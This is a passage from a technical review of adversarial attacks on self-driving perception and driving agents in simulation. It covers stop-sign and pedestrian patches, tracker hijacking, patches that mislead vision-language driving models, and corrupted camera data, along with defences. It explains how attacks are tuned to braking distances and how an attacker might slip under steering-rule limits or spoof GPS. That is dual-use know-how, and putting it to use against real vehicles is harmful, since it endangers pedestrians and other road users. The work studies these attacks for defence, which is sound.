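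Both studies used the SVL simulator, not CARLA. The mechanism still applies, because the tracker, the planner's braking rule and the car's stopping distance would work the same way if a tester connected the pipeline to CARLA. The 2023 study took its detection rates from real videos, so the quality of the simulator's images didn't matter. However, the zero-violation results don't automatically apply to CARLA's Leaderboard agents. Many of these are end-to-end driving models without a separate tracker, so the arithmetic for *H* and *R* doesn't describe them.

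### Attacks designed for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues suspected that the attacks had failed because their designers had ignored how a car approaches a sign. They redesigned the attacks in two ways and called the result SysAdv.

The first change concerns the training pictures. Earlier methods showed the optimiser stop signs in a range of sizes, with every size equally likely. A real car takes pictures at regular intervals, and the sign's width in pixels is *s* = *fL*/*D*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *L* the sign's real width and *D* the distance. At a constant speed *v* and a frame rate *η*, the number of frames per pixel of size is

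*ηfL* / (*v* × *s*²)

A sign therefore appears at a given small size far more often than at a given large one. Suppose it is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres and 240 pixels wide at 5 metres. If training uses all sizes equally often, 57% of the training pictures show the sign from 5 to 10 metres away, where the car takes only 14% of its frames. Only 14% of the pictures show it from 20 to 40 metres away, where the car takes 57% of its frames. Wang and colleagues corrected this by choosing each size *s* with probability proportional to 1/*s*².

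The second change limits training to the distances at which an error can affect the stop. This range runs from the minimum braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign. Limiting the range also makes the optimisation easier. In a separate simulated test, a patch trained for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 70.5% of frames on average. A patch trained for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in 51.9% and hardly worked between 5 and 20 metres.

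The following results are for an attack called FTE on the newer detector YOLOv5. They show the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign on the real road:

| Distance | Clean sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
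| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The redesigned attack hides the sign in nearly every frame before the car gets that close, and the violation rate rose from 0% to 100%. At 30 mph, the car can still stop from 15 metres, which gives it about seven more frames, and the detector finds the sign in roughly half of them. If *H* is 4 and the misses are independent, the chance of four detections in a row in seven frames is about 19%, close to the simulation result of 2 stops in 10 runs. The attack apparently succeeded mainly by preventing a track from forming, so the tracker's long memory didn't help.

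At 25 mph, the attack failed until the researchers changed it again, and then caused only one violation in 10 runs, which is weak evidence. The three redesigned attacks had violation rates of 10% to 100%, compared with zero for the originals under the same conditions. On average, either change alone raised the rate by only 20 to 28 percentage points, while both together raised it by around 70.

The overall per-frame success rate was a poor guide to which attack caused more violations. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a rate of 62.3%, lower than the 71.2% of the original RP2 attack on YOLOv2. Yet the redesigned attack caused violations in 80% to 100% of runs at 30 and 35 mph, while RP2 caused none at the one speed where the comparison was valid. The attacks targeted different detectors, but ranking them by success rate would still have put them in the wrong order.

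The redesigned attacks assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, including the distance at which it starts to detect clean signs. The braking distance is easier to find, since an attacker can estimate it from the speed limit and typical brakes.

### When ordinary attacks get through

The original attacks also caused some violations when Wang and colleagues changed the car's settings. They tested FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with two braking strengths and three trackers, which used settings from Apollo (*H* = 4, *R* = 6), Autoware (*H* = 3, *R* = 5) and a research paper (*H* = 4, *R* = 40). The original attack caused no violations with any tracker when the car braked at 6 m/s², but it caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs at 3.4 m/s². The redesigned attack caused violations in at least 90% of runs in all six combinations.

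Braking strength mattered more than the tracker's memory in this test. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance the original attack hides the sign in every frame. But the detector also misses the sign in about three-quarters of frames at that distance when there is no patch. The published table contains no runs without a patch for these settings, so some of the violations might have happened anyway.

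The Apollo and Autoware settings also show that a 2-second memory isn't universal. If the tracker deletes a track after six misses, an attack that works in 90% of frames has a 53% chance of deleting it in any given six frames, again assuming independence. A tester who uses a research tracker with *R* = 40 may therefore overestimate how well a real pipeline withstands a hiding attack. Every study that tests a modular pipeline should report *H* and *R*.

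Pedestrians are a more worrying exception. Wang and colleagues also tested a published adversarial T-shirt, with a pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. They inserted the pattern digitally into videos of real people, measured the detection rates and replayed them in the same simulated pipeline. The collision rates, with 10 runs for each result, were:

| Speed | Design | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
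|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Original | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 mph | Redesigned | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 30 mph | Original | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 30 mph | Redesigned | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 35 mph | Original | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 35 mph | Redesigned | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The original T-shirt succeeded because it already worked at the distances that mattered. It hid the person from YOLOv2 in 86% to 100% of frames between 15 and 45 metres, so a car at 30 mph had little chance of creating a track in time. The test is limited because the patterns were digital and the published table has no collision rates for ordinary clothes. Still, trackers did not make hiding attacks harmless for these cars, despite what the stop-sign results might suggest.

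An attacker can also exploit the tracker. In tracker hijacking, which Jia and colleagues developed, a patch removes an object's box and makes the detector output a similar box slightly to one side. The new box is close enough to match the old track, so the tracker estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the attack ends, the track may have drifted too far to match the real object. The false track then remains for up to *R* frames, and the real object needs *H* detections before it gets a new track.

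When three consecutive frames were attacked in 20 video clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, hijacking succeeded almost every time, while attacks that only removed the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. A parked car could appear to move into the road for about 2 seconds, long enough to trigger an emergency stop. Making a car ahead seem to leave the lane is probably less dangerous, because the car is missing from the tracks for only about 0.2 seconds with the recommended settings. These results come from recorded video, so they show what happened to the tracks but not whether a car would have braked or crashed.

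### How few studies measured the driving

The survey by Shen and colleagues showed that most published attacks lack this kind of evidence. None of the attacks it covered directly targeted prediction or planning, the stages that turn a perception error into a driving decision.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked specifically for attacks on deep-learning models that caused system-level failures. Their search for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 returned 9,748 results. Filtering for suitable journals and conferences left 1,125, and reading titles and abstracts left 30. After following citations to and from these papers, the researchers had 50 candidates and kept 21.

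The search terms were very broad, and the filter removed papers because of where they had appeared, so 21 out of 9,748 is not the share of attack papers that measured driving. The drop from 50 to 21 is more informative, although papers were excluded for several reasons. Some had tested their attack only on a dataset or on video from a human-driven car. Others had run it against an automated vehicle but reported only the model's errors.

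The 21 papers also can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed, because a paper had to report a system-level failure to be included. A careful study in which the car always stopped would have been left out. Most of the 21 used simulators, most often SVL and CARLA. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note in the June 2026 journal version that 18 papers dealt with cars and three with drones, and that only one reported collisions with pedestrians.

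No more recent count seems to show whether the share of system-level tests has risen since 2022. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) sorts 48 studies of perception attacks by whether the researchers worked in simulation, with a dataset or in the real world. These categories don't show how many studies tested the whole system, because a researcher can use a simulator and still test only the detector. For real vehicles, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still describes a "critical gap" in understanding how different kinds of attack affect a system's behaviour.

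## Tests with altered objects in the scene

Since 2019, researchers have also used CARLA to test how complete driving agents react to altered roads and altered clothes on pedestrians. Most of these agents use end-to-end driving models without a separate tracker, so a misread image can affect the steering or brakes more directly than in the stop-sign tests above. Some attacks stopped the car or sent it off the road. Others fooled the model, but the rest of the agent kept the car on course.

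### Painted lines on the road

*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that puts black lines on the road in CARLA 0.8.2. The lines look like skid marks or traces of roadworks and would confuse few human drivers. An earlier version of the work, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and Gill, 2019), presents it as the first end-to-end attack on autonomous driving in simulation.

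The researchers mainly targeted a model that came with the simulator and had learned to imitate human drivers. It received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn right at the intersection", and returned steering, throttle and brake values. It didn't predict waypoints, and no rule checked its output. The researchers chose drives that the agent completed with few or no infractions on a clean road. They then recorded how much of the car entered the opposite lane or left the road, and the force of any collisions.

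A program searched for harmful lines by choosing their positions and angles, running the whole drive and using the result to choose the next lines. This method, Bayesian optimisation, doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it involved up to 1,000 drives of 20 to 40 seconds each, with the same agent in the same place. A real attacker would need a copy of the agent and an accurate simulation of the street.

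The table shows the outcomes of 600 runs for each type of drive. One run can appear in several infraction columns.

| Drive | No infraction | Opposite lane | Off the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

These figures are not success rates for a particular pattern, because the program kept trying variations of lines that had already worked. They also depend on the quantity being maximised. For the table, the program maximised the total absolute difference between the steering angles in the attacked and benign runs. When it maximised the plain sum of the steering angles instead, 99% of the straight drives had no infraction. A car that swerves left and then steers right to recover has a sum close to zero, so the program gave its best attacks low scores. A tester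 who used only this sum would have concluded that the agent was almost immune on straight roads.

On the right bend, the model steered right with a value of 0.58 on the clean road, but left with a value of 0.18 when the black lines were added. Boloor and colleagues traced which parts of the image most influenced the model. On the clean road, it mainly followed the double yellow line in the middle. When the black lines were present, it responded most to them, much as it responded to the kerb on a left bend. The researchers therefore suspect that the model treated the lines as a kerb and steered away from them.

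They also tried to make the car take a different exit at a junction without committing any infraction. This was much harder. The success rate ranged from zero, for making a car turn left when it should have gone straight, to 25.9%, for making a car go straight when it should have turned right.

Many agents now have the controllers and override rules described earlier, and they cope with harder traffic than agents did in 2019. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a driving score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive for SimLingo, an agent built on a language model. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 86.97 for a newer agent, which still failed on 28% of the routes even without an attack. The 2019 results are therefore useful mainly for showing that a simple change to the road can cause a crash,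 and they provide little evidence of how vulnerable current agents are.

### Patches against three Leaderboard agents

Wong and colleagues attacked three agents that had at least some of the extra components the 2019 model lacked. TCP (2022) and NEAT (2021) predict waypoints and have GPS-based rules. Rails (2021) predicts control commands directly and doesn't use GPS targets. The researchers left the agents' code unchanged in the main tests and judged success by the Leaderboard's records of infractions and route completion.

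The tests used two places in Town 2, a straight section called Road #5 and a right-hand bend called Turn #2. All three agents drove through both without infractions when there was no patch. The stopping patches were on Road #5. The steering patches were meant to move the car into the opposite lane on Road #5, and to make it miss the bend on Turn #2 by accelerating straight ahead.

The stopping patches worked on all three agents, preventing the car from completing its route. With TCP, the car drove past a patch of random noise, so the optimised pattern caused the stop. All three repeats with TCP gave the same result, but three are too few to establish a high success rate.

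The closed loop probably makes a stopping patch more effective. Once the car has stopped in front of the patch, its camera keeps taking nearly the same picture, so the model's prediction is unlikely to change. The GPS rules don't help, because they compare directions and a stationary car isn't going in the wrong direction. The test shows that a patch can cause a needless stop, but it doesn't measure how often another vehicle would then hit the stationary car.

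None of the steering patches worked at first, although the researchers found that they did mislead the models. On Road #5, TCP's predicted waypoints pointed left, as intended, but the agent didn't steer left.

### How the rule and the controller blocked the steering attack

To see how an agent can ignore its own model, suppose that the agent allows the waypoints to differ from the direction of the next GPS target by up to 15 degrees. (This limit is invented, since each agent has its own settings.) On a straight road, the attack then fails as follows:

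1. The camera photographs the patch, and the model predicts waypoints that curve to the left.
2. The agent calculates the aim angle, the direction from the car towards these waypoints. Suppose it is 25 degrees to the left.
3. The rule compares this angle with the direction of the next target point on the route, which is straight ahead. The difference is more than 15 degrees, so the agent discards the model's angle and uses the target's direction, 0 degrees.
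4. The PID controller receives an angle of 0 degrees and keeps the steering wheel nearly straight.
5. The car stays in its lane. In the next frame, the patch may mislead the model again, but the rule corrects the angle again.

The researchers checked this explanation by disabling the rules. They also injected the constant left turn described earlier, with the rules active and disabled.

| Test | TCP | NEAT |
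|---|---|---|
| Patch, rules active | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Patch, rules disabled | Leaves lane | Stays in lane |
| Constant left turn, rules active | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Constant left turn, rules disabled | Leaves lane | Leaves lane |

The rules fully explain TCP's result. NEAT stayed in its lane on Turn #2 even without its rules, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its PID controller. The patch only weakened the right turn the model predicted, and the controller still steered far enough right.

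This can happen because the controller's output depends partly on the sum of past errors, so it responds only partially to a sudden change. In an invented example, the controller has *K*ₚ = 1, *K*ᵢ = 0.1 and *K*d = 0, and the aim angle has been 10 degrees to the right for ten frames. If the angle stays at 10 degrees in the next frame, the output is 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 21. If a patch halves the angle to 5 degrees, the output is 5 + 0.1 × 105 = 15.5, which is only about a quarter lower.

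A constant left turn of 10 degrees overcomes this memory. The output becomes −10 + 0.1 × 90 = −1 in the first frame, which is slightly to the left, and reaches −10 after ten frames. This matches the table, where NEAT's controller resisted the patch but not the constant left turn. An attacker would therefore need a patch with a stronger or longer-lasting effect, which may be difficult to make if the patch leaves the camera's view as the car turns.

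### What the steering results leave open

Wong and colleagues also analyzed the routes in the Leaderboard's scenarios and found that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in Town 2. They did not run driving tests at all these locations. At the other locations, up to 70% of the total, the rules alone might not prevent an attack. The rules blocked the attacks at both test locations, so the driving tests don't show how TCP would behave where the rules give less protection.

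The researchers did not report any steering attack on Rails, which would have been a useful comparison because it has neither waypoints nor GPS targets. If steering patches had worked on Rails, the case that rules protect agents would have been stronger. All three agents date from 2021 or 2022 and rely on cameras alone, so the results don't show whether an agent with lidar would stop for a flat patch on an empty road.

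The attacker knew only the model and did not try to get around the rules. Someone who knew about a 15-degree limit could try to turn the car by only 10 degrees. At 6 metres per second, a car pointing 10 degrees to the left moves sideways by about 1 metre every second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it would cross the line in less than a second. An attacker could also choose a place just before a left turn, where the next target is on the left and the rule might allow an early turn into oncoming traffic. Neither attack is certain to work, but the failure of patches designed without knowledge of the rules doesn't rule them out.

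The protection also depends on the correct target points that the simulator gives the agent. A real car would have to work out similar points from a map and an estimate of its own position, and an error of a metre or two in that estimate would exceed the 0.85 metres in the example. Wong and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't falsify the GPS signal. One who could might use the rule against the car.

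### Pedestrians in patterned shirts

Unlike a patch on the road, a pattern on someone's clothes can move along with the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put a pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts to make a car stop for a stop sign that didn't exist. The pattern was a picture of a red camellia, whose colour and shape resemble a stop sign, with small changes optimised so that YOLOv5, an object detector, would detect one. YOLOv5 detected a stop sign in 32.57% of test images with the altered flower and 0.66% of those with the plain one.

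The researchers tried the 27 driving agents available through PCLA and found that only SimLingo stopped properly at a stop sign and drove on when there wasn't one. They suspect that the others had learned to ignore stop signs because the Leaderboard penalises violations only lightly. SimLingo also describes the scene in text, so the researchers could count how often it mentioned stop signs and pedestrians.

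The researchers ran the test at a junction in Town07 after removing the real stop sign. In preliminary trials, the altered flower picture stopped the car when it was on a stop-sign pole or an unrealistically enlarged pedestrian. It failed on a pedestrian of normal size, so the researchers split the picture between two people. The person on the left was slightly behind the other, so the two halves looked like one larger picture from the car's camera. In some tests the pedestrians stood still, and in others they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, which kept the picture in view for longer.

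Each configuration had 10 runs. A stop counted as a success only if the car came to a complete halt and SimLingo reported a stop sign as the reason. The last two columns show the average number of times per run that SimLingo reported a stop sign.

| Pedestrians and shirts | Stops, standing | Stops, walking | Sign reports, standing | Sign reports, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, no picture | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
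| One, plain flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 19.2 | 14.4 |
| One, altered flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Two, no picture | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| Two, plain flower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 26.3 | 23.0 |
| Two, altered flower | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 25.8 | 22.3 |

SimLingo's reports of stop signs were a poor guide to how the car drove. It reported more stop signs when the two people with the altered flower stood still than when they walked, but the car stopped only when they walked. With no pedestrians, it still reported an average of six stop signs per run, although the junction had none. The counts are also hard to compare because a run had no fixed length, and a car that slows or stops processes more images.

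The researchers think walking worked because the picture stayed in view and repeatedly prompted the car to slow down. The car was already moving slowly when it reached the junction, so further reports of a stop sign could bring it to a halt. The pedestrians may also have made the agent more cautious just by walking near the road. In one run, the car stopped for an imaginary sign even though both shirts were blank.

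The evidence that walking made a difference is fairly good. If it made none, the chance of all five stops with the altered flower falling in the 10 walking runs would be about 1.6%. The evidence that the optimised pattern helped is much weaker. If it worked no better than the plain flower, a difference at least as large as five stops against three would occur in about a third of such experiments. When only half of the picture was visible, the altered and plain flowers each caused three stops with the left half and two with the right. The optimisation was essential for fooling YOLOv5, but against SimLingo, most of the effect may have come from the red flower itself.

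Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report statistically significant differences between one and two pedestrians, but their tests compare SimLingo's individual reports rather than whole runs. Reports from the same run are not independent, so the tests overstate the certainty. The researchers write that the plain flower could work, and suggest that someone wearing one might cause a stop unintentionally.

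The two people would find it quite hard to achieve a 50% chance of success on a real street. In the simulation, their walking speed was set from the car's true speed, and they were always in the right position for its camera. Real attackers would have to judge the car's speed and their own position while walking, and they would have enough time only if the car were slow. The result also covers only one agent and one junction.

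### Other attacks on vision-language models

SimLingo is one of a growing number of systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. Some of these systems produce driving commands. Others describe the scene and recommend an action in words, and a dangerous recommendation on its own is only a component-level result.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) tested three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA's Town04. In one scenario, the car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a 1-square-metre patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel was meant to make the model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian crossed. In the other, the car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h towards a billboard with a 2-by-1-metre patch, which was meant to make the model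 recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

The attacker didn't need the models' weights. The program made small random changes to a patch, checked whether the model's answer moved closer in meaning to a sentence such as "The driver should turn right to exit the highway", and adjusted the patch accordingly. This took about 6,000 queries per patch. A roadside attacker couldn't send that many queries to someone else's car, but could send them to a publicly available copy of the model.

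| Model | Unsafe advice without patch | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, motorway | Pedestrian mentioned without patch | Pedestrian mentioned with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

LeapVAD's output mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and included the unsafe advice in 68.4%, so it included both in at least 16.6% of frames. Preserving the model's ability to detect pedestrians would therefore not be enough to make its advice safe.

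Fernandez and colleagues describe their experiments as closed-loop, but they do not report whether any collisions or lane departures occurred. The patches might well have caused some, because the unsafe advice typically lasted for six to eight consecutive frames, half a second apart. But a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop within about 6 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s², and LeapVAD gave the unsafe advice in only 45% to 62.5% of frames at distances of 3 to 7.5 metres. A late correct answer might therefore still have let the car stop before hitting the pedestrian in some runs.

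The reported timing on the motorway is inconsistent. The patch became visible at about 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That allows about seven frames at half-second intervals, but the researchers report 8 to 12 per run. The car may have driven more slowly than stated, or the frames may have been closer together. The published comparison also lacks a random patch as a control.

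*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also used CARLA to attack Dolphins, but only to generate images. The researchers rendered 6,000 images from distances of 5 and 10 metres and several camera angles to train the attack, and evaluated the model's answers. This method can show that a camouflage pattern works from many viewpoints, but not whether it would change a car's course.

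*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a closed-loop test of an attack on LMDrive, a vision-language agent running on the Leaderboard with CARLA 0.9.10.1. The attack changed the camera images directly, at intervals of 50 frames, and did not alter the street. It reduced the driving score by an average of 18.87%, compared with 6.78% for other attack methods. The average alone doesn't show whether the car crashed more often or completed less of its route.

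In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) also altered images, but tried to keep the changes invisible to people. On recorded CARLA images, their attack on SimLingo succeeded in 87.14% of daytime cases and 85.98% of night-time cases, where success meant a collision, leaving the road or a large deviation from the lane. Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to compute, or 134 simulation steps at 20 Hz. That is far too slow for an attack on a moving car. For closed-loop tests, Zeng and colleagues propose counting blocked cars separately from cars that leave the road or their route, which would avoid one of the main weaknesses of a single driving score.

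Even direct counts of accidents can be hard to interpret if the agent drives badly without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes closed-loop attacks, not necessarily in CARLA, on driving models that reason in words before they act. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on the part of the system they targeted. But some attacks seemed to prevent an incident by pushing an already unstable car into a different kind of failure. One of the models, Alpamayo 1.5, often left the road even when it wasn't attacked.

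## Tests with corrupted sensor data and shared perception

A tester can corrupt the data on its way to the driving agent instead of changing what the car drives past. Researchers have done this in CARLA with camera images, lidar scans and the data that cooperating cars send each other. Some of these attacks left the car barely able to drive. However, many of the results come from very few runs, and in some cases an agent scored higher under attack than in its run without an attack.

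### Blur, interference and ghost objects

Sahu and colleagues tested the three camera attacks described earlier (blur, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects) on two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both agents feed camera images and lidar scans into a neural network that predicts waypoints. The attacks left the lidar working.

Both agents drove the same 1,130-metre route through dense traffic. Neither committed an infraction in its benign run, but Interfuser drove so slowly that it ran out of time after 74.24% of the route. The blur attack had these results:

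| Images blurred | Transfuser's score | Transfuser's drive | Interfuser's score | Interfuser's drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | No infractions | 74.24 | No infractions, ran out of time |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 2 collisions | 70.0 | 1 red light |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 3 collisions | 26.13 | 1 collision, 1 red light, ran out of time |
| All | 0.13 | 11 collisions, 3 red lights, stuck after 65% of the route | 1.47 | 2 collisions, 1 red light, stuck after 9% of the route |

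With every image blurred, Interfuser drove only about 104 metres, 45% of that outside its lane. On average it was 5.13 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.14 metres in the benign run. A working lidar was not enough to keep either agent on course.

The published collision counts don't identify what the cars hit, but we can sometimes work it out from the penalties. When every fourth image was blurred, Transfuser had three collisions, which gave a penalty factor of 0.18. Under the Leaderboard's formula, the car must have hit one pedestrian and two vehicles (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). By the same reasoning, Interfuser's single collision in the corresponding run was also with a pedestrian. Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre in that run was 0.13 metres, compared with 0.23 metres in its benign run, so the drive would have looked harmless if judged by lane deviation alone.

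More blur always meant a lower score. The other two attacks produced no such pattern:

| Attack | Transfuser, all images | Transfuser, every 4th | Transfuser, every 11th | Interfuser, all images | Interfuser, every 4th | Interfuser, every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
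| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Strong interference in every image stopped Transfuser after about 3 metres, without an infraction. With interference in every fourth image it drove perfectly, but with interference in every eleventh it had three collisions. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the strips cover something important in the image. Chance differences between runs could explain the pattern equally well.

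The researchers also write that the ghost-object attack becomes more effective when each pixel may change by up to 8 instead of 4. In the six direct comparisons, the higher limit lowered the score three times, made no difference twice and raised it once.

Interfuser's three scores of 100 are about 26 points above its benign score. It finished the route in all 15 runs with ghost objects or interference, so it avoided the timeout that had taken those points off its benign score. The corrupted images may have prevented some of its needless stops, or the benign run may have been unlucky. The benign run and the run with every fourth image blurred ended within about 5 metres of each other, so something at that place may have delayed the car. A few more benign runs would have helped to show which explanation is right.

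### What a single route can establish

The tables give whole numbers of infractions and no spread between runs, so each score appears to come from one run. The results for continuous blur are still fairly convincing, because two agents failed almost completely and both drifted much further from the lane centre than in any of their other runs.

The moderate scores are much weaker evidence. A Transfuser score of 60 means one collision with a vehicle, and both agents have accidents without any attack. *Efficient Fusion and Task Guided Embedding for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports average driving scores of 33.1 for Transfuser and 33.6 for Interfuser over three runs in the harder of two Town05 test settings.

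The two flawless benign drives therefore don't prove that infractions are rare on this route. If each agent normally committed an infraction in half of its drives, there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing none in these two. With only one route, the study also can't show which attack is most dangerous in general.

### Why a few bad images can matter

An attack on every eleventh image leaves about 91% of the images clean. If the agent handled all the clean ones correctly, it would look quite reliable in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, one wrong action can still cause problems after the next clean image arrives.

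Suppose a car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. One corrupted image makes the model predict waypoints beyond the stop line, and the car starts to roll. The next image is clean, but it shows the junction from slightly further forward. In the model's training data, cars in that position were probably already turning, so the model may continue the turn. Other drivers then brake or swerve, creating a situation that would not have occurred in the benign run.

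The clean images can also correct the mistake, as with any single misread frame, and most moments in a drive are less sensitive than the start of a turn. A sparse attack is therefore most likely to do harm if it happens to hit when the car is close to a decision.

Some of the collisions may be only indirect results of the attack. Sahu and colleagues point out that even a slight change in one command can alter the car's later course and the behaviour of the surrounding traffic. An attack could therefore delay the car by half a second, and the agent could then make an ordinary mistake in traffic it would not otherwise have encountered. Adding random noise to the same images, the control recommended earlier, would help to distinguish these collisions from those the attack caused more directly.

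### Interfuser's safety controller

Besides waypoints, Interfuser's network predicts where other objects are and which traffic rules apply. A safety controller uses these predictions to restrict the car's steering, throttle and brake commands. Sahu and colleagues credit this controller with making Interfuser more robust than Transfuser, and the collision counts support this. Across the 15 runs with ghost objects or interference, Transfuser had 35 collisions and an average score of 38, while Interfuser had 10 collisions and an average score of 62.

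In the same runs, however, Interfuser ran nine red lights and Transfuser only one. Lidar still detects a car or a wall when the camera images are corrupted, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, which probably explains these violations. A safety controller can only enforce a rule if the agent perceives the facts the rule depends on.

The controller also made the car slow. Sahu and colleagues attribute the timeout in the benign run to the controller's caution, including unnecessary stops. Some passengers might accept a slower ride for fewer collisions, although unnecessary stops also carry risk.

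Interfuser and Transfuser also have different neural networks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the controller caused the difference. Wong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by disabling their agents' GPS rules and repeating the attack. The same test on Interfuser would show how many collisions the controller prevents.

### Attacks that are too slow for a moving car

Collision rates over many runs are more informative than single scores. *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* (Huang, Ellis and Belguith, 2025) reports them for two standard attacks on camera images. The Fast Gradient Sign Method uses the model's internals to calculate whether each pixel should become brighter or darker to increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. The Simple Black-box Attack has no access to the internals,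 so it tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that make the output worse.

Both attacks raised the collision rate from 12% to over 60% in the city and from 3% to over 95% on the motorway. They also reduced the time to collision.

The attacks in their current form are too slow to work on a real car. Huang and colleagues set a limit of 50 milliseconds for the whole process from camera image to driving decision, and found that even the fastest attack would have to be at least 60 times faster to meet it. That attack takes about 3 seconds per image, during which a car at 110 km/h travels more than 90 metres. The collision rates therefore show how badly the car would drive if someone could alter its images in time.

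### A detector with perfect accuracy on recorded images

Sahu and colleagues also propose a defence, a small neural network called AD² that checks the camera images for signs of an attack. It receives the images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive time steps. One part compares the overlapping views from the three cameras, and another compares the two time steps. The network then labels the current images as normal, blurred, affected by interference or containing ghost objects.

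The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 pairs of successive image sets from one CARLA route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. Some pairs combined a clean time step with an attacked one, as happens at the start or end of an attack. The detector classified every test pair correctly. CyberDet, an earlier detector, reached 98.1% with about 20 times as many parameters. A standard measure of image sharpness detected all the blurred images but none of those with ghost objects.

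The detector's perfect accuracy is less impressive because the training and test images contained the same three attacks. The test doesn't show how the detector would respond to other kinds of attack or to rain on the lens. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that fooling the detector too would require extremely precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. That is plausible for the blur and interference attacks, but an attacker who can rewrite the images digitally doesn't face this difficulty.

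False alarms could also be a problem. The detector raised none on 1,780 normal pairs, but its false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17%, which at 20 checks a second is roughly 120 false alarms an hour. A system could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but it would then respond more slowly and might miss sparse attacks.

Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to an alarm by switching to a backup controller that parks it safely. They leave this to future work, so their tests don't show whether detection would have prevented any of the collisions. A suitable test would repeat the attacked drives with the detector and backup controller running. It would also need drives without attacks to count needless stops, which matter more because an attacker could trigger the detector on purpose to stop the car.

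### Training the driving model to resist attacks

Another approach is to make the driving model itself less sensitive. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly looks for the small change to the input that harms the model most, then adjusts the model to perform better on the changed input. For a model *f* with parameters *θ*, this means minimising

average over all training examples of max L(*y*, *f*(*x* + *δ*)), with *δ* no larger than *ε*

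Here *x* is the input, *y* the correct output, *δ* the added noise, *ε* its size limit and *L* the model's error. The maximum is the largest error an attacker can cause within the limit, and the model is trained to reduce it.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end driving models with internal stages for tasks such as detection, mapping and planning. Its method, MA²T, adds noise to the images and to the data that pass between stages. It chooses the noise to increase the total error of all stages, and adjusts the weight of each stage during training so that none dominates. UniAD needed three rounds of this extra training, each lasting a day.

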